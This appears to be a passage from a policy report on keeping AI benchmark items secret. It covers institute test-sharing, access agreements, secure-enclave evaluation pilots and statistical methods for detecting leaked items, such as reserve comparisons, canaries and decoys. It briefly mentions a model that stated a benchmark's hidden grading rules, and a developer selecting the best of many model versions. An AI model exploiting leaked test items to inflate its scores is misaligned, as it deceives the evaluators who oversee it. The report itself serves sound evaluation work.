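| Agents: hacking | UK | Two public benchmarks | Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped read the transcripts |

Most of this material was public, so the exercises show that institutes can divide the work of a test, but not that they will trust each other with secrets. The French hacking benchmark is the closest they came to sharing a secret test. France gave it to the United Kingdom, which ran each of the 13,000 prompts ten times on Mistral Large, an open-weight model. The Network calls the benchmark "internal", which may mean only that France had not published it. The Network doesn't say what the United Kingdom was allowed to do with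 the benchmark afterwards.

Other members then analysed transcripts from the hacking tests. A transcript normally includes the prompt as well as the reply, so anyone who read one from the French benchmark also read a test item. An institute that shares transcripts as results may therefore reveal part of the test without realising it.

It is also unclear whether some other material was secret. The Network doesn't specify whether the AILuminate prompts came from the practice set or the secret one. Singapore ran the translated prompts and experts in each language reviewed the replies, so if the prompts were secret, many more people saw them. UK AISI describes the tasks in the third exercise as coming from public benchmarks, but France and Kenya also added new ones, which may or may not have been public. UK AISI's list of participants for that exercise does not include the United States.

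These extra readers were useful. In Paris, human reviewers found mistakes in the automatic scoring, particularly in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. In the exercise on agents, the two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time. In the hacking part, the agents ran into software faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the agents might have done better without the faults. Members who saw only the scores would have attributed every failure to the models.

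A joint test of secret items would need some of these checks, but with fewer people reading the items. The organisers could give each translator a different set of items, so no translator sees the whole test. But then a difference between the Korean and Kiswahili scores might come from the items rather than the language. Translating one shared set of items into every language would allow that comparison, and only the shared items would be read in every country.

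The guidance that the Network completed in July 2026 should make joint tests easier to compare, but UK AISI doesn't list access to secret items among the guidance's subjects.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI work together more closely than the Network does as a whole. In July 2026 they tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an earlier version of the Chinese model that had stated hidden grading rules on Terminal-Bench. As UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains, they used a small number of public and private benchmarks. They named two:

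- ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, asks a model to exploit 41 flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then.
- "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

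UK AISI describes "The Last Ones" as one of its own *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model can practise attacks. The two institutes don't say whether it was one of the private benchmarks, which of them ran it, or whether CAISI received a copy. UK AISI might have run the simulation itself and sent CAISI only the scores. A joint report can therefore come from any of the three arrangements, and it doesn't prove that both institutes saw the items.

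The institutes limited their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, but gave no details. When they published on 23 July, Moonshot had released the model but not its weights, which it planned to publish by the 27th. If the institutes had to use servers they didn't control, they had good reason to hold back their most secret items until they could run the model themselves.

Contractors may also know the content of such tests. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a message from UK AISI thanking the security company for designing and building ranges that the institute's research relied on. SpecterOps sells ready-made and custom ranges for testing AI. Nothing suggests that it has shared UK AISI's designs with other customers, but an institute that lends such a range to a partner should tell the partner who built it.

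There is therefore no public evidence that the institutes regularly exchange secret items. They may do so under confidential agreements, and they would be sensible not to reveal which items they hold. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for secure computation, to study evaluations in which the benchmark, the model or the data must stay confidential. CAISI evidently sees some value in working with other organisations without exchanging everything.

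### Terms of an access agreement

Institutes that want to share secret items need written rules. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* is a useful starting point because its full text is public. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a NIST research programme in which volunteers talk to companies' chatbots. The agreement governs NIST's access to a chatbot, not another body's access to test items, so some of its terms would need to change.

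The agreement names two NIST researchers as principal investigators and requires the company to name its own. The rules for a shared pool should go further and list everyone who can open an item, because a general permission for "staff" would extend to every new employee. Each person should have access only to the items their work requires.

The ARIA agreement limits NIST to one research project, described in an appendix, and bars it from using the company's software for oversight or certification. In a shared pool, the statement of permitted purpose should specify which models a member may test and whether the member may publish the scores. The agreement should forbid members from using items to train a model or write a commercial test. It also has to cover small uses that seem harmless, such as pasting an item into a chatbot to check its wording.

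The terms on logs are the least suitable for a secret pool. The chatbot runs on the company's servers, and the company may keep its own record of the conversations. It may publish only its chatbot's side of them, but the agreement doesn't explicitly ban training on the rest. That is acceptable for conversations about meal plans and television spoilers, but with secret test items it would allow the leak that the pool is trying to prevent. Members should have to get the developer to promise not to keep the prompts, and the custodian should record each time someone opens an item or runs it on a model. These records can refer to items by number so that the log doesn't become another copy of the test.

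NIST may pass on the company's software only as the agreement allows. It may use contractors but stays responsible for meeting its obligations. A pool should require the same of its members and ask them to name their contractors, including cloud providers and translators, in advance. The custodian can then refuse to show the items to any contractor that also works for developers.

Either side can leave the ARIA agreement with 30 days' notice. NIST must delete the company's software and access details within 60 days of the end of the project, but may keep one copy in a secure place to show that it followed the law, including the rules on federal records. A government member of a shared pool may have the same duty, so it could be unable to keep a promise to delete everything. The pool could instead ask the member to encrypt the last copy and restrict access to its records staff. The member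 should delete all other copies, including transcripts and backups. The custodian will usually have to take the member's word for this, which is another reason to hand out few copies.

An agreement must also settle what happens to the items a departing member wrote. If the member takes them, the remaining members lose part of their test and can't easily compare new scores with old ones. It would be simpler to let the pool keep using contributed items until it retires them. NIST has a similar right to keep using the chatbot replies it collected before a company withdrew.

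Disputes under the ARIA agreement go to American federal courts. A foreign government might not accept that, and may prefer an understanding that no court can enforce. The main penalty for breaking the rules would then be losing access. The ARC Prize Foundation already relies on similar penalties. It can remove a cheater's results from its leaderboard, announce the removal and bar the cheater from future tests.

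### Staff who change jobs

People who know the items may later work for a developer. The ARC Prize Foundation requires its staff and board members to disclose any shares they hold in a laboratory whose models it tests, and any advisory role or past or pending job there. They must then stay out of decisions about testing that laboratory's models or publishing the results.

A recent British case shows why such rules need to be clear in advance. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder unrelated to the NIST programme of the same name. In September 2026 he took a job at Anthropic, and the government reportedly let him stay on as chair at first. Anthropic said he would stay out of agency business that concerned the company, but he resigned soon afterwards. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of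 ARIA* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asks how the government had assessed the conflict of interest and whether it would review its rules on moves to technology companies.

The case, which did not involve test items, shows the limits of asking someone to stay out of certain decisions. Staying out prevents a biased decision, but a person who has read the items will still remember some of them. A pool should therefore cut off a reader's access when they start discussing a job with a developer, rather than when they leave. It should also keep a record of which items the reader has read.

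Limiting how many questions each person reads makes it much cheaper to replace those questions if the person leaves. At the $1,400 assumed earlier for writing and reviewing an expert question, replacing 100 questions would cost $140,000, while replacing all 960 would cost about $1.34 million. Full replacement will rarely be necessary, since few people can recall hundreds of questions in detail. The custodian could instead stop using the questions that person has read on the new employer's models, but it would then have fewer items for comparing that developer with others.

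A long ban on working for developers would protect the items better but make hiring harder. Specialists who can judge a difficult question about chemistry or hacking have other options, and many would refuse a job that closed off most of their field for two years. Most testing bodies could probably ask for no more than a few months' notice, with no access to items during that time.

### Public records and classified material

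Governments can't always promise to keep a document secret. Freedom-of-information laws in Britain and the United States let anyone ask a public body for its records. Both countries' laws have exemptions that might cover test items, including ones for some confidential commercial information, but a member can't guarantee that a court or regulator will agree that they apply. British law can also cover records that someone else holds on a public body's behalf, so the items may still be subject to it if a custodian holds them.

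An access agreement should require a member to tell the custodian about any such request before answering it, and to claim the exemptions that apply. The agreement also needs to allow legitimate disclosures. The ARIA agreement states that it doesn't override employees' rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Without a similar term, a pool's secrecy rules could discourage someone from reporting that a testing body had hidden a dangerous result.

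Classification can restrict access too much. Suppose a government pays for a third of a set of chemistry questions and then classifies them because the answers could help someone build a weapon. Staff without a security clearance would lose access, and the foreign partners who paid for the rest might too. Before ordering such items, members should decide who may classify them and which clearances each country will recognise. They may conclude that the most dangerous questions should be kept out of a shared pool.

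### When trust between governments changes

Even a carefully written agreement depends on governments that may change their minds. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reports that delegates at the Seoul meeting that July wanted access to relevant American information before any similar step.

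UK AISI had been testing Anthropic's models before release. But its director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament in a letter that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving access to any organisation outside the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, which also says that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

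Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The White House wanted to ensure the models were secure before partners received them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The British government insisted that the two countries were still working closely together. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

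The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told reporters that by October UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But according to The Indian Express, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

These reports concern access to models. None mentions test items, and the two institutes may have gone on sharing those as before. But a government that can restrict models at short notice could probably do the same with test items held by one of its agencies. The June ban was shorter than the 30 days' notice in NIST's ARIA agreement, so a notice period would have given partners no protection.

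If a pool's only custodian were an American agency, a similar order could cut foreign members off from items they had paid for. The pool could keep an encrypted backup in another country and divide the key between two members, so that neither could open it alone. This would protect against a sudden ban without letting more people read the items. The backup wouldn't help a member that had lost access to the models, since that member would have the items but no new models to test. The agreement could let such a member stop paying for new items until it regained access.

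## Testing a developer's model without handing over the items

A closed model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, usually stay on the developer's servers, so every test run sends the prompts there. A pool's items can therefore leak to the developer in its first week, even if its members are careful, its suppliers are honest, its custodian is strict and no one breaks a rule.

The risk of a leak grows with every test. Suppose each run through a developer's servers has a 1% chance of leaking the items, as in the earlier example about fees. A pool that tests 20 models a year then has an 18% chance of at least one leak, even if its members never make a mistake. Testing 20 models isn't unusual. *M-GATE*, the language benchmark with private items, tested 53 models in 82 configurations.

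A tester has four main options, listed here from the weakest protection for the items to the strongest overall:

| Way of testing | What stays secret | Whom the tester must trust | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The weights | The developer, without any special promise | The tester pays for use and for replacing leaked items |
| Contract against logging and training | The weights, and the items if the developer keeps its word | The developer's staff and systems | Both sides pay lawyers; the tester bears most of the loss from a breach |
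| Copy of the weights | The items | Its own staff and any cloud company it uses | The tester pays for hardware and security; the developer risks theft of its model |
| Secure enclave | Both | The chip makers, the software and whoever verifies it | One side rents the hardware; both pay for legal work and code review |

### What each side wants to hide

If only the tester had secrets, the developer could simply send it the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the harder, two-sided problem with four sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a *mutual privacy problem* when both pairs overlap:

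P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need the model's weights, training data or design details, which a developer has commercial reasons to hide. The developer usually doesn't need the test items, but it does want to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting what it learns. The easiest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, which means seeing the prompts.

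Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators should also be able to hide their methods, and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. Software in some of the company's cars used steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect official tests, and reduced the emission controls at other times. If Volkswagen had known less about the test, its software might not have recognised it so precisely. An AI developer doesn't need such software, because it usually knows when an outside test is happening and controls the system throughout.

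When test items are secret, it is better for the developer to tell evaluators more about its model than for evaluators to tell the developer more about their tests, because the developer can explain how the model works without reading the items. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would still rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew. However, after METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped METR find worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach.

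### The ordinary interface

Most outside testers use an interface much like the one customers use. Some also get higher request limits, lower prices or permission to train the model further, but the developer can still see their prompts. This arrangement protects the developer's secrets well, while the secrecy of the test items depends on how the developer normally stores and reuses data.

MLCommons recognised in version 1.0 of AILuminate that prompts can reach model vendors during testing, a problem covered in row 021 of the questionnaire by Ghosh and colleagues. The suggested remedies are to keep the prompts away from developers, to combine signed test runs with human review, or to confirm with all of a developer's engineering staff that nobody will record the prompts. MLCommons marked the signed runs and human review as not adopted. According to another row, it did refuse to run the official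 test on demand, which at least limits how often a developer receives the prompts.

Some testers accept that a developer could see the items they send, but send only some of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, tested OpenAI's o3 on only its semi-private puzzles. Under this approach, the most capable closed models are never tested on the most closely guarded questions. A government that keeps questions about biological weapons secret would probably want to test those models on them.

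### Promises not to log or train

A contract can make testing through the ordinary interface safer without any new technology. The developer promises not to store the prompts, not to train on them, or preferably both. Both promises are useful because a company that stores prompts but never trains on them could still let its staff read them and write similar training questions. If the company promises only to delete its logs, it might use the prompts before deleting them.

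Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", meaning they keep no record of the customer's requests. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether outside evaluators get this option, or whether anyone could verify that a developer was following it. They also knew of no cryptographic method that could prove an interface's operator wasn't logging requests. Researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs for private audits of AI models. These proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. But that work protected the model and assumed the developer could see the whole audit.

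Google relied on contracts and systems designed not to log prompts before it tried an enclave. In Google's announcement of the enclave pilot, Isaac and two colleagues write that these measures had long kept outside parties' test prompts confidential. *Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report, which all three co-wrote, is more cautious. It warns that prompts could still get into later training by accident, even with both measures in place. The caution seems justified, since a contract can't prevent an engineer from misconfiguring a server.

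A tester should ask for a contract that covers backups, abuse monitoring and any cloud company that runs the model for the developer, rather than accept a general promise of confidentiality. The contract should also name a person who will confirm the settings before each test. A company that records traffic to detect abuse may have to exempt the tester's account, and the tester needs to know whether it has.

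Enforcement is harder. Under AILuminate's rules, MLCommons may restrict a developer's use of its trademarks, publicly correct the record or permanently ban a system, even for an accidental violation. It checks compliance partly through periodic declarations from developers. The licence for version 1.0's practice prompts forbade training on them, but Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons had not adopted signed agreements with developers to the same effect.

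A penalty also deters little if the tester is unlikely to notice a breach. If the tester has a one in ten chance of noticing, a $300,000 penalty costs a careless developer only $30,000 on average. The tester may not even be able to negotiate a $300,000 penalty, because most outside testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse the test.

One alternative is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest this, but note that developers would have to give up some control and that both sides would have to trust the intermediary. For a secret pool, the intermediary would be one more organisation whose staff could leak the items, though using one might still be safer than sending the items to ten developers.

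### Handing over the weights

A tester with a copy of a closed model's weights can test it the way CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, without the developer receiving any prompts.

A tester with a copy of the model can also examine its internal activity, not just its replies. The tester can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, so it needs fewer repeated runs to measure average performance. These are good reasons for a safety institute to ask for the weights, even if it isn't worried about leaks.

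Developers have a strong reason to say no. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The expert pool budgeted earlier would cost about $2 million in its first year. If a $50 million model and that pool each had a 1% chance of being stolen, the average loss would be $500,000 for the developer and about $20,000 for the tester. These figures leave out the harm if a stolen model helped criminals or a hostile government.

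*Double Blind Evals* reports that some evaluators receive weights for high-stakes work, but that they tend to have close relationships with the developer or work as its employees. Its writers knew of no outside evaluator that had received readable weights of a frontier model so that a benchmark could stay secret.

A government could require developers to hand over weights, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written requirement could seriously weaken the models' security. Each tester would need to guard weights far more valuable than its own test items. NIST's AITE programme relies on volunteers instead. That may work well for small scientific models whose owners want a score, but a company with a leading commercial model has more to lose.

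### How an enclave keeps both secrets

A secure enclave is designed for customers who don't fully trust the company that owns the computer. The owner of an ordinary server can read the data in its memory, or run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results. An enclave makes both much harder.

The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys that key when the enclave stops. A cloud company that removed and examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

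The enclave also has to show which software it is running. As the software loads, each layer computes a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, of the next layer before starting it. Even a slight change to the software would change the hash. The chip signs the full set of hashes in a report called an *attestation*. The tester checks the signature, compares the hashes with the ones it expects and sends its prompts only if they all match. The tester also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

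Those checks are only useful if the tester knows what the approved software does. Ideally, the source code is public and the builds are reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical program with an identical hash. Without reproducible builds, the tester knows that a fixed program is running but can't independently establish which one. The tester always has to trust the chip maker to some extent, because it supplies the lowest layers of software and keeps their code secret.

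A further difficulty in testing an AI model is that each side may want to hide part of its code from the other. *Double Blind Evals* proposes breaking the hidden code into small, public operations. Each side can hide the order in which its code uses these operations, while a program checks that the hidden part calls only those on an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not sending data over the internet. The tester can then have some confidence that the model's hidden code won't copy the prompts elsewhere, without learning how the model works.

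### The 2026 double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first use of this approach with a commercial company's own model and a closed benchmark. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and MLCommons supplied secret AILuminate prompts. AVERI, which otherwise does not conduct audits itself, ran the test. OpenMined provided PySyft, the open-source software that manages the exchange. In a separate run, Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

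MLCommons took the prompts from AILuminate's reserve, so no model had ever processed them. This matters because an enclave can't make prompts secret again once a developer has received them. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
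2. One of them launches the enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks which software the enclave is running.
4. If their code has to fit closely together, they exchange fake versions of the model and the test to develop against. They can skip this step when the model uses a standard interface.
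5. Each party sends its real code and secret material into the enclave through an encrypted connection.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, apart from any hidden parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the results to whichever parties they agreed on. The enclave then shuts down.

The pilot ran on a single virtual machine in Google's cloud. The machine had one NVIDIA H100, an AI processor that has 80 gigabytes of memory and can run as an enclave. Its Intel chip encrypted the main memory with a feature called Trust Domain Extensions. The technical report cites an overhead of less than 5% for this kind of computing, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from measurements during the pilot.

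AVERI encrypted the prompts, then decrypted the replies, which its staff judged. Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies, and AVERI couldn't see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The technical report gives no safety score or prompt count, so the pilot is evidence about the method rather than about Gemini. Staff can judge a modest number of replies by hand, but a full test of 12,000 prompts would need automatic judges as well.

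The protection was weaker in practice than in the design. Google judged that running Gemini using only public building blocks would take too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or check it all against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this before the test, and AVERI accepted it. But the code AVERI couldn't inspect handled every prompt, so AVERI had to trust that it contained nothing harmful.

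The operating system had a similar weakness. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders can't produce an identical copy to confirm the hash.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google was vouching for its own system. In theory, a cloud company would have to conspire with a chip maker to break into an enclave, but here the cloud company was also the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide the prompts. Isaac and colleagues state flatly that Google can't see an evaluator's prompts, which is too strong given the limits that they and their co-writers describe in the technical report. Compared with an ordinary interface, the pilot made an accidental leak into training data much less likely. It offered less protection against a deliberate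 effort by Google to read the prompts.

A tester could reduce this dependence by running the test on another company's cloud and having an independent service verify the attestation. The developer might object to putting its weights on a rival's machines, although an enclave is meant to make that safe.

The procedure also doesn't check that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. AILuminate's rules require an advertised system to have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested one, but a developer could upload a safer version for the test. An enclave can establish which files it ran, but someone would then have to compare them with those used in the commercial service.

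### People were the main bottleneck

*Double Blind Evals* reports that legal agreements, code review and coordination between the partners took more effort than the computing. That effort affects whether an enclave is worth using. In the earlier fee example, avoiding one exposure at a 1% risk saves about $3,000 on average. For the whole pool of expert questions, which would cost about $1.68 million to write and review again, it saves $16,800. A computing overhead of a few percent on a short test would hardly matter, but a few weeks of work by lawyers and engineers would cost more than either amount.

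The harm from false scores could justify a higher price. Repeated use could too, because partners who have already agreed on the terms and software would have less to negotiate the next time. The pilot's partners want to automate most of the checking, so that a user would see something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial that ran into the same bottleneck. In 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic to try out the process with material that was already public.

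| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester** | UK AISI | AVERI, then Singapore's institute |
| **Developer** | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| **Model** | GPT-2, a public model standing in for Anthropic's own | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| **Test** | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private prompts |
| **Cloud** | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
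| **Chips** | AMD processor, NVIDIA H100 | Intel processor, NVIDIA H100 |
| **Attestation checked by** | Microsoft and NVIDIA services | Google services |
| **Model's code** | Open to the tester, including the model's design | Partly hidden from the tester |

In 2024 the participants needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the time. They spent the rest agreeing what to run. The test used five questions and a model that nobody needed to protect, so it is weak evidence of how long lawyers would take to approve a test involving real secrets.

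The 2024 trial was better in one respect, because neither Microsoft nor NVIDIA was the developer under test. But the tester could see the model's whole design, which most companies would refuse to reveal. By 2026 Google could hide some of its code, but AVERI had to accept code it couldn't inspect. Neither trial both hid the developer's code and let the tester fully check what it did.

Larger models will make both problems harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one H100, while leading models can have more than a trillion parameters and need many processors. The pilot's partners next aim to link many enclaves through encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could then reveal details of the model. They note that researchers have broken earlier secure chips with such indirect methods, although manufacturers learned from those attacks.

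### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

The American government began working on the same problem a few months before Google announced its pilot. On 27 March 2026 CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined, and they plan to run confidential evaluations using PySyft and later software. CAISI expects the results to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including their effects on workers' productivity.

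The announcement doesn't name a developer, model or secret benchmark, so it is a research plan rather than evidence that CAISI can already test closed models without exposing its items. The arrangement has the same legal form as the one for DualChem, so CAISI can't pay OpenMined.

Other funders have paid for much of the software. OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving with several years of support, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter with early funding. Because the software is open source, testers can use it without buying a licence and can check the code for flaws that might favour one of those companies. They still have to pay for cloud hardware and for people with the skills to check the code.

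### Leaks that an enclave can't stop

An enclave protects items only while they are inside it. Before the 2026 pilot, suppliers had written the AILuminate prompts under strict confidentiality terms, and MLCommons had not shared them widely with its working groups. But the suppliers still knew the prompts, and AVERI's staff handled them during the test. Any of these people could have leaked the prompts without Google's involvement.

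An enclave therefore helps a shared pool more when more of the pool's leak risk comes from sending prompts to developers. In the earlier example, six members with a yearly risk of 3% each gave the pool a 16.7% chance of a leak. If two of each member's three percentage points come from sending prompts to developers, a perfect enclave would cut the pool's risk to 5.9%, and the cheapest pool size would rise from six members to about ten. If only half a point comes from developers, the pool's risk would fall only to 14.1%, and members would gain more from better control over their own staff and copies than from an enclave.

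An enclave also doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and choosing the one that scores best. This was one of the worries about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. *Double Blind Evals* mentions a laboratory that privately tried 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the best result. The custodian should therefore limit official runs too and decide in advance which results it will publish.

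In principle, a custodian could use the same technology to protect the items from members. The custodian would keep the only copy, and members would send in their own code and receive results without reading the questions. Neither trial tested this arrangement. Members could no longer spot mistakes in the items, and the suppliers would still know the questions they had written.

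## Finding leaks and replacing spent items

Good security makes a leak less likely, but a custodian still needs ways to notice one. Leaked items may end up in training data, so the custodian can check whether a model does suspiciously well on them. Even if the items stay secret, the pool can become less useful if developers receive so many scores that they learn what the test rewards. To prevent this, the custodian has to limit how many scores it gives out.

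### Comparing old items with unused ones

Suppose a model gets 82% on 500 old items and 76% on 500 unused ones of equal difficulty. The gap is 6 percentage points. The standard error shows how large a gap luck would typically produce:

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

Dividing 6 by 2.6 gives a *z* of about 2.3. If nothing had leaked, a result this strongly in favour of the old items would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

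That is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't proof. A pool that tests 20 models a year would have about an 18% chance each year of at least one false alarm this large. A custodian could investigate at a *z* of 2 and wait for a *z* of 3, or other evidence, before accusing anyone.

The comparison also misses small leaks. If a developer got only 50 of the 500 old items and its model answered them all correctly, its score on the old set would rise from 76% to just 78.4%. The custodian would need nearly 5,000 items in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

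Few pools have that many to spare. The expert pool budgeted earlier had 960 questions in use and 240 in reserve. A check that used the whole reserve could detect a gap of about 6 points. Checking every quarter with 60 reserve questions would catch a large leak sooner, but only if the gap were at least about 11 points. Each check through a developer's ordinary interface also exposes the reserve questions, so the custodian can't treat them as unused next time. Running the checks in an enclave would help limit this exposure.

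MLCommons has adopted this kind of comparison for AILuminate. Row 044 of the questionnaire by Ghosh and colleagues deals with the test leaking onto the internet. There, MLCommons committed to adding new prompts periodically and looking for statistical differences between results on new and old ones. The questionnaire gives no threshold for deciding that a difference indicates a leak.

### Models that cannot have seen the items

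The old items may simply be easier. The ARC Prize Foundation meant all the evaluation sets in its first puzzle test to be equally hard, but the public set looked easier than the private one. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists several possible reasons: the sets were small, models might have trained on the public puzzles, solutions might have been tailored to them, or the sets might never have matched in difficulty. The gap alone wasn't enough to determine which reason was right.

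A custodian can tell a leak from a difference in difficulty by testing other models that can't have seen the items. The best controls are open-weight models that were released before anyone wrote the items and that the custodian can run on its own machines. If these models also score 6 points higher on the old items, those items are probably easier. If they score equally well on both sets, a leak becomes the more likely explanation for the suspect model's gap.

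One control isn't enough, because luck affects its results too. If the two models' errors are independent, subtracting the control's gap raises the standard error from 2.6 to 3.6 points, and *z* falls to about 1.7. With ten controls, *z* is about 2.2. Comparing results item by item can do better, since a question that is hard for one model is often hard for others. The controls also need to be reasonably capable, because a model that fails almost everything can't show which set is harder for a strong model.

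*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a new Thai legal benchmark, provides a useful baseline of this kind. It divides 1,670 questions drawn from court decisions into 500 secret test items, 498 public items and a reserve of 672. The researchers ran 13 open-weight models on their own hardware. Each model's scores on the secret and public sets differed by 0.05 points on average, and never by more than 0.16, on a ten-point scale. A new model that scores much higher on the public set has therefore probably trained on it. A model trained on both the public and secret items might show no gap, so to find a leak from the secret set, the researchers would need to compare scores on it with scores on the reserve.

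The ARC Prize Foundation also watches the gap between models' scores on its public and semi-private puzzles. It expects models to overfit to the public ones, so a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private set has leaked too. But the gap will also narrow if models become good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

The foundation accepts a score from a newly submitted open-source system only if its public and semi-private results agree within a fixed range. The range is 10 points for the first version of the test, 3 for the second and 15 for the third, because the difference in difficulty between the sets varies by version. The 3-point range looks too strict for 120 semi-private puzzles. If a system solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so an honest result would fall outside the range by chance about half the time, even if the public score were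 exact.

### Marker strings, web searches and decoys

A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique piece of random text that testers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it, and testers can check whether a model reproduces it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues put one in every file they release.

Putting a unique string in the test file works well against accidents if the developer cooperates. It helps less with a secret pool, because a prompt that the developer logs during a test comes without the rest of the file, including the string. Adding the string to the prompt would let the developer know that it was a test. MLCommons had not adopted unique identifiers for AILuminate's items, according to row 050 of the questionnaire.

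Accidental marks, such as the misspelling "examble" that Baidu's model reproduced, can serve the same purpose. But a mark is only good evidence of a leak if it appears nowhere else. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once described colours in an ARC puzzle as "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although its instructions didn't mention ARC or its colour code. *ARC Prize 2025* treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC data. The public puzzles use the same code, so the model's use of it isn't evidence that any secret puzzle leaked.

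The custodian can also search the web for its items. According to rows 004 and 044, MLCommons had not adopted a search for existing copies of its prompts or continuous monitoring. A search takes little effort and may find items that someone uploaded carelessly, but it can't find prompts in a developer's private logs. Typing a secret item into a search engine also reveals it to the company that runs the engine, which may train models. It would be safer to download a large copy of the web and search it locally, or to search only for a marker.

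A decoy is a fake item that the custodian stores with the real ones but never uses in a test. It has an answer that nobody could work out, such as the year an invented company moved its office. If a model later gives that year, it has probably seen the decoy. With ten decoys and 100 equally likely years for each, a guessing model would get two or more right about 0.4% of the time.

Decoys are more likely to miss a leak than to raise a false alarm. As in the MATH experiment, a single copy in the training data may barely change a model's answers and be detectable only in its underlying probabilities. A tester who has the model's weights can measure those probabilities for a decoy, but many commercial interfaces don't show them. Asking about a decoy reveals it to the developer, so each one is best used once. MLCommons had not adopted test data of this kind, according to rows 023 and 049.

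### A different copy for each member

If all members hold the same text, none of these checks can show which one leaked an item. To help trace leaks, the custodian can write two versions of each item and randomly choose which one each member gets.

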